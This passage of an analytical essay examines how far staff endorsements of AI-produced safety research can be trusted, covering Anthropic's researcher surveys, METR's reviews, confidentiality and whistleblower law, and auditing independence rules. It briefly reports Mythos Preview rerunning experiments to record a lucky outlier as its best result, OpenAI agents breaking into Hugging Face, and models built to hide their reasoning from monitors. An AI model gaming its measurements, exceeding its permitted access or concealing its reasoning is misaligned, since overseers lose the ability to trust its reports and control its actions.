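METR also doubted that staff could judge such things well. Its randomised trials of software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It expected people to do even worse when guessing the upper limit of what a model could do after barely using it.

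The review also found that one of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic counted that person as a no. Anthropic told METR that the respondent had clearly been answering a different question. In its original review, METR called the miscount a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

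METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than in a questionnaire. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded largely by its own testing of the model and by the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. Private material from Anthropic also helped. Evidence from public use isn't available when a developer first decides whether to release a model. In February the decision-makers had the survey, their impressions and tests that had mostly become too easy for the model.

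### Survey faults and employment effects

Most of these faults would have distorted independent experts' answers too. An outsider's estimate of 30% would still have been counted only as "under 50%", and leading wording can influence anyone.

Following up on only one kind of answer also biases the result, even without pressure on respondents. Suppose six of 16 people misread a question, and three wrongly answer yes while three wrongly answer no. Their mistakes cancel out in the total. If the surveyor then speaks only to those who said yes, the three mistaken yeses are corrected to noes but the three mistaken noes remain, so the final count is wrong by three. Anthropic had a sensible reason to query answers that looked inconsistent, but it could have checked all 16 people's answers for inconsistencies.

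If the 16 had been a random sample, five dissenters would suggest that between 11% and 59% of technical staff would have dissented at first. Asking 200 people would narrow that range a good deal, but the answers could still be wrong, because 200 colleagues can share the same mistaken idea of what a model can do.

Employment adds other pressures. The respondents were aware that answering yes could create work for people they knew, and their own company asked the follow-up questions in direct messages, which are not anonymous. The experiments on auditors and negotiators described earlier give reason to expect some bias even without such messages, but its direction is hard to predict. Researchers at an AI company might give a higher estimate out of pride in the product, or a lower one because they are reluctant to call a junior colleague replaceable.

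Anthropic put the question only to employees, so the survey can't separate the effect of employment on the answers from the effect of bad survey design. Five of the 16 employees gave answers inconvenient to the company despite the leading title, which is some evidence against the idea that staff simply give the answer the company wants. However, none of those five answers appeared in the company's summary, which is what most outsiders read.

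METR's agreement suggests that the staff were right about Opus 4.6, but it is little evidence of how they would have answered if the truth had been inconvenient.

A second survey adds to doubts about how informative the answers were. In April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, but this time did not follow up.

| Answer | Opus 4.6, at first | Opus 4.6, after follow-up | Mythos Preview, no follow-up |
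|---|---|---|---|
| Can already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Likely within three months (for Mythos Preview, a 50% chance) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Less likely than that | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The share of people outside the "unlikely" group fell only from 31% to 28%, although the model had improved considerably. With so few respondents, this could be chance. It could also mean that the question measures how people interpret "replacement" more than it measures the model. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would again have lowered the numbers, but did not say why it didn't hold one.

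### A better survey

METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of each person's access to the model and how long they had it. It also wanted respondents either to have an option such as "under 1%" or to be able to enter any percentage. The company could publish the first answers next to the final ones, and whoever follows up could speak to every respondent without knowing their answers.

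Anthropic also had no preset rule for what result would count as ruling out the threshold. It expected only that a model above the threshold would receive many yeses. A rule such as "if the average estimate is above 5%, we treat the model as above the threshold" would make it harder to explain away awkward answers.

Percentages would also let the company find out which of its staff forecast well. A common method gives each forecast a penalty of

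(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If Opus 4.6 had not become a replacement for a junior researcher by May, someone who had said 40% would score 0.16, and someone who had said 1% would score 0.0001. One forecast proves little, but after several models the company would know whose estimates to trust. Someone would first have to define what counts as a replacement, which would have been useful in February as well.

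None of this removes the conflict of interest. A developer could measure its effect by giving the same questionnaire to outsiders with the same access to the model and comparing their answers with the staff's. The same comparison would work for endorsements of AI-produced safety research, and would probably be more informative there because some of the staff endorsers would have worked on the research themselves.

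### Changes since February

Anthropic relied less on surveys after February, but it still relied on staff judgement. For Mythos Preview, the judgement that the model fell short of the threshold came mainly from the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was hard to show to others. One executive's impression gives outsiders less to examine than a survey of 18 people, which at least produces a count.

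To make the judgement easier to follow, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. One also shows how AI-produced research can mislead. After finishing a task to speed up some code, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as its new best result.

By then the threshold had also changed. It now required either that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that automation had dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. This partly met METR's objection, in its May review, that AI could speed up research enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

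In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models still did not meet the threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February's report to "low", although a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating as unchanged.

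The August report added a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Mowshowitz reports that a new internal model scored 62.8% on the rest, and that Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This is better evidence than polling staff because the problems are real and have known answers. But the 85% mark is itself a staff judgement, and reaching such a mark may have little effect on what Anthropic concludes. Opus 4.6 passed the February cut-off of 0.60, and Anthropic still concluded that the model was not at the level of an entry-level researcher.

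In September Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research is done by AI. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

On November 5, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research and a separate study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. For the study, it interviewed Anthropic's staff and spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

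METR also looked at informal staff polls, in which employees using the most capable internal model thought that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure doesn't measure the pace of progress because, as Anthropic itself had argued in April, doubling everyone's productivity would not double the pace. A self-report can therefore be far from the quantity that a safety policy depends on.

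People were still directing the research throughout. The February question of whether a model could take over one junior job would therefore have been a poor warning of the acceleration METR measured.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In his full statement, carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to its policy.

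Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold. The numbers alone don't establish this, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of a doubling, and only the acceleration that AI caused counts towards the threshold. If the true figure is 1.9 and AI caused two-thirds of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.6 times the old one. Even with far better data than Anthropic's 16 respondents could offer, someone would still have to judge whether that is "dramatic".

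## Confidentiality and the value of an endorsement the company has cleared

People outside an AI company usually can't tell what a staff member's endorsement left out, or whether a colleague refused to endorse the same study. Contracts restrict what staff may disclose and sometimes what they may criticise, and the company often has a say in what they publish. Some of these restrictions exist for good reasons, but they all affect how much a published endorsement is worth.

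### What staff may not say

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. At an AI developer, this can include model designs, training methods and much of the record of experiments. Employees must keep these secrets even after they leave, and developers go to court over this duty. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI (*xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets*, The San Francisco Standard, 2025). xAI alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal system on the day he gained access to about $7 million from selling his shares. He did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

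The duty of confidentiality mainly prevents endorsers from giving the reasons for their verdict. An employee may be allowed to say that a new method compares well with the company's production training, but not to describe that training.

Developers can also require approval before staff publish. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, wrote in a post on leaving OpenAI in October 2024 that the company had increasingly limited what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). He showed little sign of a grudge and listed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who had commented on drafts of the post. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left earlier that year, was harsher, telling Fortune (2024) in August that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to that report.

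A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even when every fact behind the criticism is public. Confidentiality rules, at least as written, restrict favourable and unfavourable information alike, but a non-disparagement agreement restricts only criticism. A former employee who has signed one may say that a study is sound but not that it is flawed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter of June 2024

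In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatening them with the loss of their vested equity if they refused. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

Vox's follow-up investigation, which North County Cruisers reposted, reported that departing staff had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. After one man declined to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI threatened to shut him out of future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can sell shares for cash, and no longer told him that it could cancel his equity. The new threat may have been nearly as effective as the old one, because shares aren't worth much to an owner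 who can't sell them.

Altman apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company broad powers to take back vested equity. His account could still be true if he signed them without reading closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019.

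Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce their promises not to criticise the company, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Outsiders do not know how many people that exception covers.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Kokotajlo had refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk. Vox reported that most former employees gave in. So for about five years, a former employee's silence was very weak evidence that they thought well of OpenAI's research. Because the agreement was secret, readers didn't know to discount that silence.

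On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They said whistleblower law was little help because it focused on illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

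The signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk and to let people raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked them to accept open criticism and to promise not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Five of the 13 signatories still worked at one of the two companies, and only one of those five, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name.

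OpenAI replied that its staff already had several ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline and question sessions with the board, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). Staff may be able to correct an error inside the company this way, but outside readers don't learn from these channels that anyone disagreed.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

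On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had been outspoken inside the company. Balesni had campaigned to preserve the "chain of thought", the written steps in which a reasoning model works through a problem. People can read these steps to see why a model acted as it did. In August he and others proposed that companies agree not to build models that hide them. He sent a version of the proposal without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

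In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the incident, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Wang had argued for slowing down AI development.

On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

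The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job," in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety groups. The company told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open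 letter*.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in an October 9 statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that raising concerns had played any part in the firings and said they forgive good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself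 the problem.

Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can find a real breach of its rules and also be more willing to look for one in people it considers difficult. It would help to know whether OpenAI has kept other employees who used disappearing messages for work, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

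Earlier cases are just as hard to judge. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, while he maintained that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 the company fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

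The October dismissals may affect endorsements, although no one has reported that any of these people lost their job for refusing to endorse a study. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is not neutral, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong. A reviewer who is unsure what the company allows has an extra reason to keep doubts about a colleague's paper private.

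### What whistleblower law protects

California's main law on the subject, *CA SB53*, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and forbids them to silence or punish "covered employees" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

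If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and their directors must see the reports every quarter.

SB 53 also bars those larger developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee, not only a covered one, is protected when reporting such a statement to the authorities. This provision comes closest to addressing an unsound endorsement, but legislators exempted statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That leaves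 a large gap, because the usual problem with an interested endorsement is that the endorser sincerely believes it.

SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the danger is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a few listed kinds. An employee who thinks a benchmark doesn't measure what a paper claims will seldom be able to show a danger that large. The law also doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from an earlier version of the bill, or explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public. Its list of protected recipients doesn't include outside safety groups such as METR. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is negligible for a company of its size, though an employee can also sue for damages.

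European protection covers more people. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) on whistleblowers has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, employers who penalize a whistleblower must show that the penalty was unrelated to the report. People may also disclose trade secrets if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. They may go public if the authorities fail to act within three months, or at once if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

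But the report must concern a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose, and a weak study may involve neither. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the protection covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, where much AI-produced research happens. The working relationship must also have a connection to EU law, so the directive probably does not protect an employee in San Francisco on an American contract.

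The US Congress has not passed a general law protecting AI whistleblowers. A bipartisan bill that would cover contractors was still pending in November 2026, after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

These laws are meant for serious danger and illegality, and they may work well in those cases. They help much less when an employee merely finds a colleague's safety study unconvincing and wants to say so publicly.

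### Good reasons for secrecy

Some information should be kept secret for safety reasons. In its reply to the 2024 letter, OpenAI cited the risk that leaks would help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI. Theft is a realistic worry. The Free Press Journal reported that, weeks before the October dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Anthropic has promised METR's staff access much like an employee's, but still withholds its models' designs because it sees a high risk of leaks.

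Publishing a technique can also spread it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report on Astra confused, but he worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor. A detailed public account of how to make a model more capable and less readable might help start such a race.

Safety research produces dangerous findings. A study of disguised harmful requests has to collect disguises that work, and a full list would help anyone who wants to misuse a model. California's legislators accepted a similar argument when they exempted employees' reports under SB 53 from public-records law, reasoning that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The signatories of the 2024 letter also accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

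An endorsement may depend on information that the company keeps secret. For example, whether people can still monitor a new model depends on its design, which developers guard more closely than anything else.

The reasons for confidentiality mostly justify hiding how something works. They rarely justify hiding that, for example, two of five reviewers declined to endorse it, because a thief or rival would learn almost nothing from that count. But a reader judging the research may find the count more useful than the endorsement.

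### How a stake and a filter weaken a yes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the research is sound than if it is unsound. The numbers that follow are invented, because nobody has measured how often AI companies' staff endorse unsound work.

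Suppose a reader is 60% confident that a result is sound (odds of 1.5 to 1), and a disinterested checker endorses 90% of sound work and 30% of unsound work. The checker's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

A colleague with a stake in the result is more generous, endorsing 95% of sound work and 60% of unsound work. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6, so an endorsement still raises the reader's confidence, but only to 70%. That increase is less than half of what a disinterested colleague's endorsement would produce.

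Now suppose the company asks five such colleagues independently, publishes any yes, and hides the refusals. If the result is sound, at least one of the five is almost certain to say yes. If it is unsound, the chance that all five refuse is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%, so the company can still publish a yes 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so the published yes, even if sincere, leaves the reader's confidence that the result is sound at about 60%.

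The same filter weakens endorsements from people with no stake, though more slowly:

| People asked, with one yes published and refusals hidden | Confidence if they are interested | Confidence if they are disinterested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 82% |
| 2 | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 62% | 70% |
| 5 | 60% | 64% |

With these numbers, a yes picked from the answers of five disinterested checkers (64%) is weaker evidence than a yes from one interested colleague who was the only person asked (70%). Bringing in outsiders would therefore be a poor remedy if the company could quietly keep asking until one agreed. Drug companies that published only their favourable trials created much the same problem.

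Published endorsements can give a one-sided picture of staff opinion even if nobody deliberately suppresses criticism. Staff who like a study put their names to it, while those who don't leave their names off and are kept from explaining why by confidentiality terms.

A refusal that readers can see is much more informative. The interested colleague refuses only 5% of sound work but 40% of unsound work, a likelihood ratio of 1/8, so a refusal lowers the reader's confidence from 60% to 16%. That is slightly stronger evidence than a disinterested checker's refusal, which lowers it to 18%, because the colleague was so inclined to say yes. A study that received four yeses and one refusal would count as endorsed under the filter, but if the company published all five answers, the reader's confidence would fall from 60% to 54%.

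Readers can't identify hidden refusals by assuming that every missing endorsement is one. If the company asks one colleague about half of its studies and nobody about the rest, a missing endorsement lowers confidence only to 53%, because nobody was asked about most of the studies that lack one.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is that endorsers may share the same errors. If all five interested colleagues said yes and the company published every answer, the reader's confidence under the model would be 94%, but that figure holds only if each colleague's mistakes are independent of the others'.

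Suppose instead that half of all unsound studies contain a flaw that nobody at the company can see. Colleagues endorse those studies 95% of the time, as often as they endorse sound ones. They endorse the other unsound studies only 25% of the time, which keeps their overall rate for unsound studies at 60%. Five endorsements now leave the reader only 75% confident that the study is sound, and 50 would do no better, because each further endorsement is as likely for a study with the hidden flaw as for a sound one. Colleagues who use the same tests and hold the same assumptions may well miss the same flaws, especially on tasks that are hard to supervise. Outside researchers trained in the same methods may miss them too, and having no stake in the result would not prevent that.

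In the model, every endorser also has the same information, although employees often have more. An outsider with only the paper might endorse 80% of sound work and 50% of unsound work. Their endorsement would raise the reader's confidence to 71%, about the same level as the interested colleague's would. An employee's greater access can therefore make up for their conflict of interest, at least when the company lets them report what they found.

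People also refuse for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as being busy. If a fifth of colleagues decline for such reasons, a refusal lowers confidence in the work to 41% rather than 16%. A short public reason for each refusal would help, where secrecy allows it.

The model treats "sound" as a single claim, but it can cover several, and each needs its own likelihood ratio. Someone who is rarely wrong about whether the code matches the write-up may often be wrong about whether the results justify a release.

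A promise to publish refusals would also change how often staff endorse sound and unsound work. Staff might refuse less often if their manager and the public could see each refusal, and a company could invite only colleagues who approve of nearly everything. If someone endorses 99% of sound work and 95% of unsound work, their endorsement raises confidence that a paper is sound from 60% to only 61%, even if nobody hides anything.

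## Independence rules in financial auditing

Investors have long had a similar problem with company accounts. Managers know the business best, but they gain when its profits look high, and shareholders can't count the stock in the warehouse themselves. Most countries therefore require listed companies to have an outside audit firm examine their records and give an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules.

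A company's own staff prepare its accounts, and nobody expects them to be neutral. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) lets employed accountants promote their employer's position as long as their statements are neither false nor misleading, and requires independence only of those who carry out audits and similar checks. An AI developer's employee who vouches for AI-produced research may do both jobs, helping to produce a result and then assuring outsiders that it is sound.

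### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors are independent in fact, or "of mind" in IESBA's wording, when they reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise their professional judgement. To be independent in appearance, they must also avoid circumstances that would probably make a reasonable and informed outsider think their judgement was compromised.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, applies two tests of accountants' independence in Rule 2-01, part of its *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. It will not treat accountants as independent if they can't judge impartially, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they can't.

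An auditor who owns a few of the client's shares may judge its accounts fairly but still not appear independent. Another may own no shares and appear independent, but miss an obvious error because they are fond of the finance director. Appearance matters because outsiders can't observe motives, which is also why rules on conflicts of interest ignore them. Readers therefore have to give a staff endorsement the weight that an average employee's would deserve, so scrupulous employees lose credibility through no fault of their own.

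### Five threats to objectivity

The international code lists five kinds of "threat" to an accountant's judgement. All five apply to staff who vouch for safety research produced by their employer's AI, some more directly than others.

A self-interest threat is the risk that a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence someone's judgement. The code's examples for employees include shares in the employer and incentive pay, and unvested stock options fit both.

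A self-review threat is the risk that people will not properly evaluate earlier work they rely on, because they or a colleague did it. The code extends this threat to technology that the accountant's employer designed. An Anthropic employee who vouches for research by Claude is therefore reviewing both an experiment that colleagues set up and the output of an AI that the company built. IESBA also warns accountants about automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output even when human reasoning or other evidence casts doubt on it.

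An advocacy threat arises when accountants promote their employer's position so far that they lose objectivity. A researcher who has told regulators that the company's automated methods work would find it awkward to conclude that those methods' latest result doesn't hold up. An ordinary conference talk probably creates little threat, since the code allows honest promotion.

Long or close relationships create a familiarity threat, because they can make a reviewer too sympathetic or too ready to accept the work. The code is about relationships with people and organisations, but a researcher who has worked with the same model every day for a year may also accept its write-ups too easily.

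An intimidation threat is the risk that pressure will deter someone from acting objectively. The code gives the example of an accountant who faces dismissal over a disagreement about how to report information. The pressure can be actual or perceived, so OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers in October could create this threat for their former colleagues.

The code allows some threats, but accountants must ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would still expect them to meet their ethical duties. If not, they must remove the cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. A staff endorser could sell their shares and decline to review their own team's papers, but they would still be an employee reviewing their employer's work unless they left the company.

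### The rules after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after years of hiding debts and overstating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron consulting services. In 2005, the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's 2002 conviction for obstructing justice, too late to save the firm.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC then tightened Rule 2-01. The European Union adopted its own rules in Regulation 537/2014, which covers listed companies, banks and insurers.

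| Threat | Main US rules | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | No direct investment in the client; no fee that depends on the result | Extra checks when one client supplies over 15% of the auditor's fees; a cap on fees for other services |
| Self-review | No bookkeeping, design of financial systems or internal audit work for the client | A similar list, plus payroll and some tax services |
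| Advocacy | No legal services; no expert opinions to support the client in litigation | No negotiating for the client, acting as its advocate in litigation or promoting its shares |
| Familiarity | Lead partners leave after five years and stay away for five | Key partners leave after seven years and stay away for three; firms leave after ten and stay away for four |
| Intimidation | A committee of independent directors hires the auditor | A board committee runs the selection and shareholders vote |

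The American ban on auditors owning shares in their clients has very few exceptions. It covers the accounting firm, everyone on the audit, their superiors, and the spouses and dependants of any of them. Someone who inherits shares in a client must dispose of them within 30 days of being free to do so. Nobody on the team that audits Anthropic's accounts may therefore own any Anthropic shares, although an employee who owns millions of dollars' worth may vouch for the company's safety research.

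An audit firm that owns no part of a client can still depend on its fees. In the EU, once a client has supplied more than 15% of a firm's fees in each of three consecutive years, the firm must discuss the threat to its independence with the audit committee of the client's board. The committee must consider having another auditor review the work. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the firm may continue the audits for up to two more years.

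The EU also limits what auditors can earn from the non-audit services it still allows. When an auditor has sold these services to a client for three years or more, the fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the last three years, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. If the audit fees were €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million, the limit would be €770,000.

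Bans on non-audit services mainly exist to stop auditors from checking their own work. The SEC first considers whether a relationship gives the auditor a mutual or conflicting interest with the client, or has the auditor audit their own work, act as the client's manager or employee, or advocate for the client. An AI developer's employee who vouches for safety research produced by its AI would fail this test because of their employment alone.

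### Rotation, later jobs and the audit committee

The evidence for rotating audit partners is weak. Rotation is meant partly to bring a "fresh look" (SEC staff, 2003). But two studies described by CPA Practice Advisor (2020) found no significant decline in the quality of reporting over a partner's five years, and little or no evidence that a new partner improves the audit. One found some signs that quality falls when a new partner arrives, perhaps because the new partner knows less about the client. A new reviewer of an AI developer's research would also have to learn its models, tools and data, so frequent rotation could make those reviews worse too.

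Changing the whole audit firm would bring a fresher look than rotating partners and staff, but would lose more knowledge. According to Treasury & Risk's *A new spin for audit* (2011), Congress considered requiring companies to change firms after Enron, but settled for rotating partners and staff after heavy lobbying by the accounting industry. The EU requires a change of firm after ten years, though member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it hires two or more firms to audit it jointly.

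Auditors may also go easy on a client because they hope to work there. Under the SEC's one-year cooling-off rule, an accounting firm loses its independence if a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client without first spending about a year away from the audit. The rule also makes it less likely that auditors will have to question someone who was their colleague a few months earlier. People who move from the client to the audit firm may not help audit any period when they worked for the client.

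The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the audit committee of a listed company responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and requires the committee's members to be independent of management. Executives therefore can't simply dismiss an auditor who objects to their figures. Rule 2-01 also requires the committee to approve the auditor's services in advance, except for some minor side services. In the EU, the committee must propose at least two candidates and justify its preference, unless it is renewing the existing auditor's contract.

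Some European Union rules make it harder for a company to hide an auditor's refusal and secretly look for a more agreeable auditor. Auditors who suspect fraud must tell the authorities if the company won't investigate, and doing so in good faith does not breach any duty of confidentiality. If an auditor resigns or is dismissed before the appointment ends, the responsible authority must receive an explanation. The published audit report must also state who appointed the auditor and how long the firm has held the post.

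Independence rules cost money, and American regulators have proposed loosening some of them. The PCAOB wants to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In May 2026 the SEC proposed narrowing a separate requirement that auditors vouch for a company's internal financial controls. About 81% of reporting companies, which account for 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, would be exempt, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. A newly listed company of any size would generally be exempt for its first five years. That could include Anthropic, though its accounts would still need an audit.

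### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment with pollution audits provides good evidence that auditors report more honestly when their incentives change. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly emissions audit since 1996.

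The system's written rules were strict. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a much stricter limit than the EU's ten years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

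The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them under a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

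In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

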